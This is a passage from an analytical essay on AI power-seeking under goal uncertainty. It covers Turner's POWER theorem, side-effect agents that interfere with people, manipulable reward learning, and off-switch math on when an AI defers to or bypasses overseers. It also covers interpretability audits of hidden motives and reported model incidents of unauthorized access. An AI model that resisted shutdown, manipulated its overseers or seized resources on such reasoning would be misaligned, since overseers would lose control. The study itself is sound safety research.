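Theorem 2.9 covers an assistant that has the same probability p of learning its goal at each step. Turner and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption. First, if someone knows only the average wait, assuming a constant probability adds as little further information as possible. Second, the best policy then does not depend on how long the assistant has already waited. Similarly, a restaurant has to stay ready if customers may come at any moment, whereas it could clean the kitchen until half past eleven if its staff knew the first customer would come at noon.

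The theorem says that the assistant should act like an agent with a known reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄*(s, γ)

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This makes the problem much easier to compute, because standard methods solve fully observed problems efficiently, while problems with hidden information are intractable in general. Substituting the earlier expression for V̄* gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

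R′(s) = R̄(s) + p × (γ / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s, γ)

The weight on POWER is the chance that the agent learns its goal at each step, multiplied by a factor that grows with the agent's patience, γ. The factor is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. An agent must stay in one of two states until it learns its goal, and the first step counts as a chance to learn. The "open" state has an average reward of 0.3 and a POWER of 0.9. The "busy" state has an average reward of 0.5 and a POWER of 0.5. Let k stand for the weight on POWER. The open state is better when

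0.3 + 0.9k > 0.5 + 0.5k

which means that k must be above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, this requires a chance of learning of only about 0.5% per step. At γ = 0.9, it requires about 5.6%. The first agent keeps its options open even if it expects to wait nearly 200 steps for an answer, while the second does so only if it expects to wait fewer than about 18.

With a 1% chance per step of learning its goal, the patient agent rates the open state at 1.19 and the busy one at about 1.00. The impatient agent rates them at 0.38 and 0.55, so it starts the work that looks best on average. Long-term goals therefore make an agent more sensitive to even a small chance of learning its goal. Doubt about the discount factor would make these thresholds uncertain too.

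### Tests in small environments

Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent designed to avoid side effects would do well when judged this way. They used two gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares that an agent moves between. In one, a crate is in the way, and the agent can reach its goal fastest by pushing the crate into a corner, where nothing can retrieve it. In the other, the agent has to avoid bumping into a person who walks back and forth.

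The researchers compared an ordinary agent, rewarded only for reaching the goal, with an agent trained by attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of unrelated goals, in this case 20 randomly generated ones, compared with doing nothing. After ten of the twenty steps, the researchers imagined telling each agent a "true" reward function it had never seen. The agent's score was the reward it had already collected under that function, plus the most it could still collect from its current position.

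Over 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher than the ordinary agent in 78% of cases in the crate environment, with a median advantage of about 10. In the environment with the walking person, it scored higher in only 49%, and the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues do not know why the results differed. When the true reward function gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect, the AUP agent's advantage was 472 in the crate environment and 495 in the other. With the signs reversed, it scored only slightly lower than the ordinary agent, by 2 and 20, so it had kept the ability to do well under both a goal and its opposite.

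These results support the score as a measure of side effects, which is what the researchers wanted to test. They are weaker evidence about agents that doubt their own goals, because neither agent had doubts or expected to learn anything. AUP also differs from POWER-seeking because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A version that penalized gains but rewarded losses behaved exactly the same way, so behavior in environments this small evidently cannot show whether an agent is preserving its options or avoiding acquiring more.

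### Keeping one's options open at others' expense

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues built agents that come closer to preparing for an unknown goal. In effect, they told the agent that another task might follow the current one, and gave it extra reward for being able to complete that task. Each future task was to reach a particular state of the environment, and every state was equally likely to be chosen. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9.

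The extra reward discourages damage, because an agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. It also has an advantage over penalizing irreversible actions, a rule that treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad. But it can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If someone eats a dish of food, any future task that needs the food becomes impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away first.

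Krakovna and colleagues prove this for a world with two states. If nobody intervenes, the agent moves from the first state to the second and can never return. By staying in the first, it keeps both within reach. It has an incentive to stay whenever

F(first) > (1 − γ) × F(second)

where F is the probability that the future task requires the given state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent interferes if there is more than about a 1% chance that it will need the first state.

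They then tested several kinds of agent in gridworlds. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a person who will eat it, and the agent's current task gives it no reason to touch the dish. The other environments contain a vase, a box, or coins surrounded by boxes, and the agent can save time by causing damage. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

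| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks possible by default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that prepared for every future task avoided all the damage, but took a longer route so that it could knock the sushi off the belt. The researchers had set the weight on future tasks as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its current task, so the experiment is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how strong it would usually be.

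The last row shows their remedy. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, and reward the real agent only for future tasks that both could complete. The dish would be gone under the default policy, so the agent earns nothing for saving it. They prove that with this reward, following the default policy is always best when the environment has no randomness and the agent has no current task.

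But an agent's uncertainty about its goal does not give it this restriction. If the dish might matter to its true goal, the agent loses something when the person eats it, even if that would have happened anyway. Designers have to add the default as a separate rule, and Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose it. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward measures the agent's own abilities, and proposes rewarding an agent for how well others in the environment can do in the future. Such an agent would have reason to leave the person their sushi.

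An agent that knows its goal can also seek power because it is still learning about the world. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that a drive to reduce uncertainty leads an idealized agent toward situations where it has more control, because it can discover more there. Learning its goal would not remove this separate source of power-seeking.

### Steering what one learns

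The agents discussed so far could not affect what they would learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask their mother.

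Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with. They call it "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world determine the goal and the agent can only discover them. A process can also be neither. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is not riggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

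In a gridworld version of the child's choice, each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it walked to her, heard the answer and walked back to collect the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The agent asked even though it already knew the answer, because only asking would make banking its goal. When both parents would say "doctor", it didn't ask. Its goal remained an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9, though it earned −0.1 by the doctor goal it had avoided learning.

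In a third case, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. The agent asked its father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2, but averaged 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. An agent that walked to its mother instead averaged 5.0.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that the goals of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent gives up reward under all of them with certainty. If asking the mother lowered the child's reward by one point whatever the child's goal, the child would still ask her and get 9, rather than ask the father and get 1.

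An agent that can manipulate how it learns its goal may be more or less inclined to seek power, depending on which goal is easiest to satisfy. Suppose a manager's answer determines the workshop system's goal, and the system can get the answer "A" by choosing its words. Acquiring control and making A is then worth 0.9 with no uncertainty, so the system is as inclined to seek power as if it had known its goal from the start. But if it could get the manager to answer that the present management should stay, and settling were worth 1 under that goal, it would prefer that answer and not seek control of the workshop. In both cases, it has a reason to want influence over the manager.

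Whether this problem affects an agent that is unsure of its goal depends on what it is unsure about. If the agent wants to satisfy the reward function that its developers used in training, it cannot change which function that was by asking a different person, because the choice was made in the past. If its goal is whatever it will later pursue, its actions may well affect what that goal is. The case is harder if its goal is whatever it would endorse on reflection, because its conclusions might depend on the order in which it considers arguments. Unless one order is correct, the agent could choose an order that leads to a goal that is easy to achieve.

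Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the agent's influence by basing its goal on what would have happened without it. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If its instructions instead refer to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message achieves nothing. But designers must define all this carefully in advance. The researchers think that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and people may want to be able to modify it in case they made a mistake.

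### Power and correction

In the delayed-specification game, the person always tells the assistant its goal, and the assistant uses the information as intended. Turner and colleagues warn that maximizing POWER may be a bad idea in other settings. An agent that shares an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, or go so far away that they can no longer reach it.

The warning follows because POWER includes anything the agent could achieve by overruling people. If locking out the workshop's managers would raise the chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 100%, control would be more valuable under all three product goals, and the system's POWER would rise. One chapter of Turner's thesis presents keeping a wide range of goals achievable as a way to limit side effects, but the next proves that optimal policies tend to seek POWER, which he regards as a reason to expect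 AI systems to resist correction.

An agent that can learn its goal only from people has some reason not to escape them. If people couldn't reach the open state, the agent would never learn anything there. That state would then be worth only its average reward of 0.3, and the agent would prefer the busy state, worth 0.5. But this gives the agent a reason only to preserve its source of information. It could still disable its off switch and keep listening to people, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

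## Whether a human's decision to switch it off tells the AI about its own goal

An AI can learn its goal from people only if what they say and do depends on what that goal is. The off-switch game guarantees this because the robot's only goal is to serve the person who can switch it off. An AI that is unsure of its own goal has no such guarantee. A person who switches it off is acting on human preferences, which may have little to do with the goals the AI thinks it might have.

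Proposing to take control and make A was worth about 0.57 when the workshop system's three candidate goals were possibilities for what people wanted. Suppose instead that the goals are the system's own and have no connection with what the managers want. The managers still approve one time in three, but their approval doesn't make the system's goal any more likely to be A, so an approved takeover is worth only 0.3. A refusal leaves the system with 0.4. The proposal is therefore worth (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.37, and the system does better to settle without asking.

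### How closely the goals must match

Let U be the value of an action by the AI's goal, and V its value by the human's goal. Being switched off is worth 0 by both. The AI is unsure of U and V, and its credences about them are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and a single number, the correlation ρ, describes how they are related. If ρ is 1, U and V rise and fall together exactly, and if ρ is 0, knowing one gives no information about the other. The human knows V and allows the action if V is at least 0. The original paper does not cover this case, but the derivation of the condition for deference is short.

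Deferring and acting have different results only when the person would stop the action. In those cases, the AI gets 0 if it defers and U if it acts, so deferring is better if U is negative on average. The AI therefore has a reason to defer only if it would conclude from a refusal that the action was bad by its own goal.

Let m be the mean of V divided by its spread (its standard deviation), and let φ(m) be the height of the standard bell curve at m. When the person refuses, the average of U is

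mean of U − ρ × (spread of U) × φ(m) / P(stop)

where P(stop) is the probability of a refusal. This is negative, and deferring beats acting, when

ρ × (spread of U) × φ(m) > (mean of U) × P(stop)

The left side is what the AI gains because refusals are not random, and the right side is what it would lose if they were.

Suppose that m is 0, so people are equally likely to allow the action or stop it, and that U has a spread of 1. Then φ(m) is about 0.4 and P(stop) is 0.5. If the AI expects the action to be worth 0.2, it defers when the correlation is above 0.25. If it expects 0.5, the correlation must be above 0.63. If it expects 1, the correlation would have to be above 1.25, which is impossible. The table adds a case in which people would probably refuse and one in which they would probably approve.

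| Mean of U | Correlation needed if people refuse 84% of the time (m = −1) | 50% of the time (m = 0) | 16% of the time (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | 0.66 |

We recover the original theorem when U and V are the same. In that case ρ is 1, m is the mean of U divided by its spread, and the condition reduces to φ(m) > m × P(stop), which is true for every m. If the mean and spread are both 1, the AI gains about 0.08 by deferring. The AI still defers despite its optimism because it expects the person to share that optimism and refuse only 16% of the time.

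Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general condition for people who make mistakes. The gain from deferring equals the variance of U times the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, minus the loss from random refusals. This formula also covers a person whose goals differ from the AI's. If ρ is positive but below 1, the person is more likely to approve when U is high, but sometimes refuses an action that is good by the AI's goal. To the AI, this person looks the same as one who shares its goal but makes errors. A sensible adult whose preferences are unrelated to the AI's goal gives it no more reason to defer than the toddler in the self-driving car.

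A correlation between a person's preferences and an AI's goal can make the AI easier to restrain even when it is too low to make the AI defer. With a mean of 0.5 and m at 0, the AI gains 0.25 by bypassing the person if the correlation is zero. At a correlation of 0.4 it gains only 0.09, so a much smaller penalty for resisting would stop it.

The condition is hardest to meet for actions that people would almost always refuse, such as taking over. If people would stop the action 98% of the time (m = −2), the AI defers only if it expects the action to be worth less than about 0.055, even with a perfect correlation. The AI already expected a refusal when it judged the action to be good, so a refusal changes its estimate very little.

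### Where a correlation could come from

The simplest source is some credence that the AI's goal is to serve people. Suppose the AI has credence c in this goal, and the rest of its credence is in a goal unrelated to human preferences, by which the action is worth g on average. Let h be the average harm that refusals prevent if the AI's goal is to serve people. The AI does better to defer when

c × h > (1 − c) × P(stop) × g

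This is much like the wager for seeking power, but here the small credence favors restraint. If V has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, then h is about 0.4 and P(stop) is 0.5. The AI then defers if its credence that its goal is to serve people is above 39% when g is 0.5, 56% when g is 1, and 93% when g is 10. So the credence needed depends on how gains under the unrelated goal compare with gains under the goal of serving people.

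Training that partly succeeded could also make the AI's goal resemble what people want. Suppose U is V plus an independent error left by training. If the error has the same spread as V, the correlation between U and V is 0.71. If its spread is twice as large, the correlation is 0.45. When m is 0 and the mean of U is half of U's spread, an AI with the smaller error defers and one with the larger error doesn't.

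There is some support for thinking that training has succeeded to this extent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". If asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a median human would, evhub would find the choice close and would probably pick Claude. This is one person's opinion, and evhub is also very worried about future systems. The comparison is relevant here, though, if an AI's own goal is whatever it would endorse on reflection.

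But a high correlation across ordinary tasks isn't enough, because the AI has to decide about one particular action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blames security failures, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model could share most human preferences and still have a narrow task that conflicts with them just when someone wants to stop it. Motivated reasoning could also lead it to dismiss a refusal it should treat as evidence.

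Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It considers severe pervasive misalignment undetected by the company "very unlikely", but accepts that the context-dependent kind may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. An AI that believed this about itself would have good reason to treat most refusals as informative. It would have less reason to do so in unusual situations where its goals might differ from people's, which is where its overseers would most want it to defer.

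### What overseers can know about an AI's goals

People might also know more about an AI's goals than it does. Developers can examine its training data and test copies of it in situations it has not met. For instance, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues traced this to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A model talking to a user would normally have no way to check its training data for such errors.

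However, an AI doesn't necessarily have reason to defer to overseers' refusals just because they know more than it does. If overseers discover that an AI has a goal they reject, they will try to stop actions that serve it. Being stopped is then evidence that the action was good by the AI's goal. Overseers' permission is therefore negatively correlated with the action's value to the AI, which does better to act whenever it expects that value to be positive. Similarly, if an opponent who has seen a card player's hand urges them to fold, the player has evidence that the hand may be good. The correlation is positive only if overseers use their knowledge for the AI's benefit or want much the same things as it does.

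Overseers could tell the AI what they have found instead of leaving it to draw conclusions from a refusal, but learning its goal may give the AI more reason to seek power.

Overseers still have limited ability to read a model's goals, mainly because its internal workings are long lists of numbers, called activations, with no obvious meaning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand these workings completely and toward research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers may learn less by reading it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

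One of the more promising tools is the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into text. It uses two additional copies of the model, one to describe an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, after training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

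Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the tool could uncover a hidden motivation. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor then tried to identify the motivation. With the tool, but without the training data used to implant the motivation, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment.

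The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, which researchers can easily check. But researchers cannot directly check a description of what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the descriptions changed as expected. For example, when they made a test scenario more realistic, signs that the model suspected a test became rarer, as expected.

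Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the tool so that its output contains fewer false claims and it can use activations from several layers of the model and several points in a text. They also found that longer training could make it worse at some auditing tasks. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its models with tools of this kind but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) lists questions that overseers would ideally be able to ask, including whether a model has an objective it would not admit to.

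A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much deference such knowledge could support. Suppose that overseers know an AI's goal 15% of the time and then stop it only when the action is bad by that goal. The rest of the time, they decide by tossing a coin. If U has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 1, deferring gains the AI about 0.05 from the informed refusals and loses it about 0.09 from the random ones, so it does better to act without deferring. Overseers would have to know its goal about a quarter of the time for deferring to be as good as acting.

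Even that may overstate the benefit, because most of these tests are designed to find something the AI knows but doesn't mention. An AI that is hiding its goal is already sure of it. Overseers give an AI a reason to defer only if they discover something about its goal that it has not worked out.

### Settled goals and useful corrections

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI with almost any settled goal has an incentive to weaken people's ability to override it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would score 100 on its goal if nobody intervened, and that there is a 10% chance of an override that would lower its score by 50. Its expected score is then 95. Halving the chance of an override would raise that to 97.5. The AI could do this without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. Clark adds that the incentive does not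 determine what the AI will do, because every method has drawbacks and may provoke the override it was meant to prevent.

The incentive reverses if overrides are useful enough to the AI. If each override also prevented mistakes that would have lost the AI 60, the AI would gain 10 on balance from each one and would lose by making them rarer. Clark therefore defines a settled agent as one that gives overrides no credit for correcting it, whether by providing information or preventing errors.

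This definition covers more agents than the word "settled" suggests. The workshop system whose goal is unrelated to its managers' wishes has no idea which of three goals is its own, but it learns nothing about them from being stopped. If it also expects no help in avoiding mistakes, it is settled in Clark's sense. An AI's doubt about its goal reverses the incentive to bypass people only when their decisions provide information about that goal that is worth more than what the AI loses by being stopped. An AI whose correlation is positive but below the threshold is not settled, but it still does better to bypass people. Clark acknowledges that moving away from settledness is a matter of degree.

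An AI can also value correction even when it is certain of its goal. A manager might stop the workshop system because the wiring is about to catch fire, and a fire would be bad whether the goal is A, B or C. U and V are correlated here because people know a relevant fact, even though they want other things. Clark notes that this reason for accepting oversight weakens as an AI becomes more competent and expects to make fewer mistakes that people could catch.

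Clark considers the reply that any AI that can understand its overseers would realize that its goal came from them, and so would treat them as authorities on it. He answers that knowing where a goal came from is different from being unsure what it is. The designers' intentions matter to the AI only if its goal is defined as whatever they intended. A person can likewise know that their values came from their parents without consulting them about every decision.

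Clark is right that knowing a goal's origin is not enough, but his requirement is too narrow. If an AI's goal is what it would endorse on reflection, people's judgments could be good evidence about that goal even though they don't define it. Training on human writing might have given the AI values that would develop as people's have, and people might have thought about some questions for longer than the AI has. Clark's own definition of settledness allows for this, since it depends only on whether overrides have corrective value.

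A settled goal of promoting human welfare would not remove the incentive either. Such an AI would have no reason to wipe people out, but it could still manipulate the few who are able to stop it, who might intervene for reasons that have little to do with welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only those it manipulates, the harm is too small to deter it unless it has almost nothing to gain. This argument fails if losing control over the AI harms everyone, as some theories of welfare imply. It also fails if the AI expects oversight to correct enough of its mistakes, because that benefit doesn't shrink when there are fewer overseers.

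Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, because ordinary training does not give a system a probability distribution over its own objectives. He concedes that this supports only half of his definition. In training with human feedback, people largely correct a model's mistakes, which might teach the model to expect correction to help.

He also thinks the case for the reversal is stronger when the AI is switched off than when its goal is changed. A refusal can help an uncertain AI work out its goal, but a rewritten goal may leave it pursuing something that was never among the candidates. The workshop system could accept a manager's refusal as evidence that it should not make A, and still resist an update that would give it the goal of making a fourth product, D.

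## How candidate goals are weighed on a common scale

An agent can average its candidate goals only if a gain of 1 under one goal counts for as much as a gain of 1 under another. Utility functions don't ensure this, because multiplying one by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. For example, if a person likes tea best and water least, and finds coffee as good as an even chance of tea or water, then utilities of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water describe those preferences, but so do 200, 100 and 0.

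The workshop example assumed that equal gains under different goals count equally. Multiplying all of goal A's values by ten changes only their units, so a system that knows its goal is A behaves as before. But a system with equal credence in A, B and C that will never learn its goal now expects 0.9 × 10 / 3 = 3 from taking control and making A, and (4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 1.6 from settling. The change of units therefore switches it from settling to taking control.

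### A modest goal and an ambitious one

Another invented case shows how much can depend on the units used to measure value. An agent holds one unit of resources. It has 99% credence in a modest goal, which is worth 1 if the agent has at least one unit and 0 if it has none. It has 1% credence in an ambitious goal, whose value rises by 1 with each unit of resources, up to 1,000. The agent can keep what it has or try to seize 1,000 units, which carries a 10% chance of losing everything.

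| | Stay | Seize |
|---|---|---|
| Modest goal (99%) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ambitious goal (1%) | 1 | 900 |
| Average on these numbers | 1 | 9.89 |
| Average with both goals running from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the agent uses the raw values, the ambitious goal dominates the decision, and the agent would attempt the seizure at any risk of failure below about 91%. Dividing the ambitious goal's values by 1,000 puts both goals on a scale from 0 to 1. The ambitious goal then counts for 1% of the decision, and the agent makes the attempt only if the risk of failure is below about 1%. The expected gain from seeking power in the wager depends on the scale in the same way.

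Rescaling the candidate goals changes how much the agent will risk for power, but not whether it wants power. If the agent could seize the resources safely and without any sacrifice, it would do so however little weight the ambitious goal had, because both outcomes would be equally good under the modest goal. A low weight restrains the agent only when seizing the resources could make things worse under another candidate goal.

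Using the raw numbers is already a choice of scale, because it makes the first unit worth the same under both goals. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) describe a similar choice of scale for two moral theories, one that values total wellbeing and one that values average wellbeing. If the scale gives worlds with one person the same value under both theories, the total view determines almost every real choice that affects population size, even for someone who finds it much less credible. If it instead gives worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people the same value under both, the average view determines those choices.

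### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The most popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. The rule averages choiceworthiness across theories, weighting each by the person's credence in it, just as an agent averages its candidate goals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) devotes a chapter to this proposal.

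The rule is attractive mainly because it accounts for how much is at stake. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If this person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, not eating it seems sensible.

But the same sensitivity can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines every choice. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a more extreme hypothetical theory, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. With enough people,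 this theory outweighs its rivals at almost any credence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is a mistake. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids it will sometimes reject an enormous increase in a possible payoff because of a tiny drop in its probability. If an agent's candidate goals agree on the value of small amounts of resources, a fanatical agent will predictably favor the goal that can use the most resources, because that goal has the highest stakes. Fanaticism could also restrain an agent. If the agent in the example moved 1% of its credence from the modest goal to one that assigned −10,000 to any attempted seizure, an attempt would carry an expected loss of 100, far more than the expected gain of about 9.

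### Giving each goal an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues look for a way to rescale theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. Range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed, makes the gap between the best and worst options the same under every theory. Variance normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues favour, equalizes the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Another method equalizes the gap between the best option and the mean. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* notes that this gap is how much utility an agent completely ignorant of its utility function would give up to discover it, since it would otherwise have to choose at random.

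The next table applies these methods to the modest and ambitious goals, treating each possible holding from 0 to 1,000 units as an option.

| What the scaling makes equal | The agent tries to seize resources if the risk of failure is below |
|---|---|
| Value of the first unit | 91% |
| Range | 1% |
| Variance, with equal weight on every holding | 0.1% |
| Variance, with half the weight on having nothing | 1.5% |
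| Gap between best and mean, with equal weight on every holding | 0.002% |

If every holding gets equal weight, nearly all of them satisfy the modest goal, so its variance is tiny. Equalizing the goals' variances therefore magnifies the loss of the first unit. If having nothing gets half the weight instead, the modest goal varies much more, and the agent accepts about fourteen times as much risk.

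MacAskill and colleagues support variance normalization with a geometric argument. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. They then set this distance to be the same for every theory. On the ordinary measure of distance, this distance is the theory's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, so equal influence means equal variance. They acknowledge that other measures of distance support range normalization or a third method, and they call their conclusion tentative.

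They object to range normalization with the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. Range normalization makes one lie as bad under the ban as the worst possible outcome is under utilitarianism, so she must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Similarly, an AI with 99% credence in the ambitious goal and 1% in an absolute ban on seizing resources would pass up any safe seizure that gained it less than about ten units. Its overseers might welcome this restraint, but it would come from the ban's all-or-nothing form, even though the AI gives the ban very little credence.

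*Intertheoretic utility comparison* defends range normalization on other grounds. Of the five methods it compares, only range normalization gives the same answer when someone adds an exact copy of an existing policy. Variance normalization can also change its answer because of information that is irrelevant to every candidate goal, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

All these methods depend on which options one counts. If the agent counts only staying and seizing, the modest goal's possible loss of 0.1 and the ambitious goal's possible gain of 899 are scaled to the same size. Staying then wins by 99 to 1, even if the risk of failure is one in a million. MacAskill and colleagues prove that rescaling for each decision can also produce cycles, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer a single scale for all decisions, with options weighted by the credences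 the decision maker had before any evidence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that it is implausible that the right choice today depends on credences someone held in the past. Without such weights, the range and variance are undefined for goals with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

### Acting on the likeliest goal

An agent could avoid comparing goals by acting only on the one it finds most credible. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time without a common scale. In the example, the agent would act on the modest goal and refuse any risk to its one unit.

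But the result depends on how one counts goals. Suppose the modest goal is a hundred slightly different goals, each needing a different kind of unit, and the agent's one unit happens to serve them all. Each then has a credence of 0.99%, so the ambitious goal, at 1%, becomes the favourite, and the agent attempts the seizure although 99% of its credence is against it. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two versions as one goal only if the agent were certain never to face a choice on which the versions differed. That would not help if the agent might someday have to choose between two kinds of unit.

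Gustafsson later found a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two goals and is about to receive evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 under the favoured goal and 1 under the other, and a cautious option, worth 4 under both. If it acts on the favoured goal, it will always choose the bold option. Whichever goal is the true one, the evidence has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the bold option is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, less than the 4 from the cautious option. An AI that seized resources for whichever goal currently looked most likely could therefore do worse by every goal it considered possible than if it had been cautious.

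Range and variance normalization fail in the same way if the agent applies them separately to each decision. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this failure if the agent always uses the same exchange rate between its goals. Gustafsson thinks that any such rate is probably arbitrary, but that using one may still be the best approach available.

### Bargaining among goals

Instead of comparing its goals directly, an agent could imagine them negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2024 version of their paper traces a proposal of this kind to Nick Bostrom and others, who suggested treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament. The paper applies a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two goals and credences c₁ and c₂, it selects the option with the largest value of

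(gain under goal 1)^c₁ × (gain under goal 2)^c₂

Each gain is an improvement on the disagreement point, which is what the parties would get if negotiations failed. Multiplying one goal's values by ten multiplies the product of the gains by the same factor for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The bargaining solution can be a lottery. If the disagreement point is the worst available result under each goal, the agent in the example attempts the seizure with exactly 1% probability. If the disagreement point is losing everything, the probability rises to about 10%. Bargaining avoids having to choose a scale, but it requires choosing a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if a person's moral theories failed to agree.

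They also find that the answer depends on whether the agent treats its decisions separately or together. Suppose the agent expects a hundred opportunities to seize resources. If it bargains once over its whole future, using the worst-result disagreement point, the chance that it ever tries is 1%. If it bargains afresh at each opportunity, with a 1% chance of trying each time, the chance that it tries at least once is about 63%, so a rule that looks safe for one decision could be dangerous in an agent that makes many.

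In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. In the published abstract, they leave open how bargaining compares with a normalized form of that rule.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory, and the representatives then bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who might give 60% of her earnings to global health charities on this basis. Sharing keeps unlikely goals from being ignored and likely goals from being overruled, but it need not discourage power-seeking. Suppose the agent also has a hundred spare machines. The ambitious goal's representative would get one and could borrow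 the other ninety-nine by promising not to endanger the unit the modest goal needs. The agent would then use all hundred to gather resources, as long as it could do so safely.

### Voting in reinforcement learning

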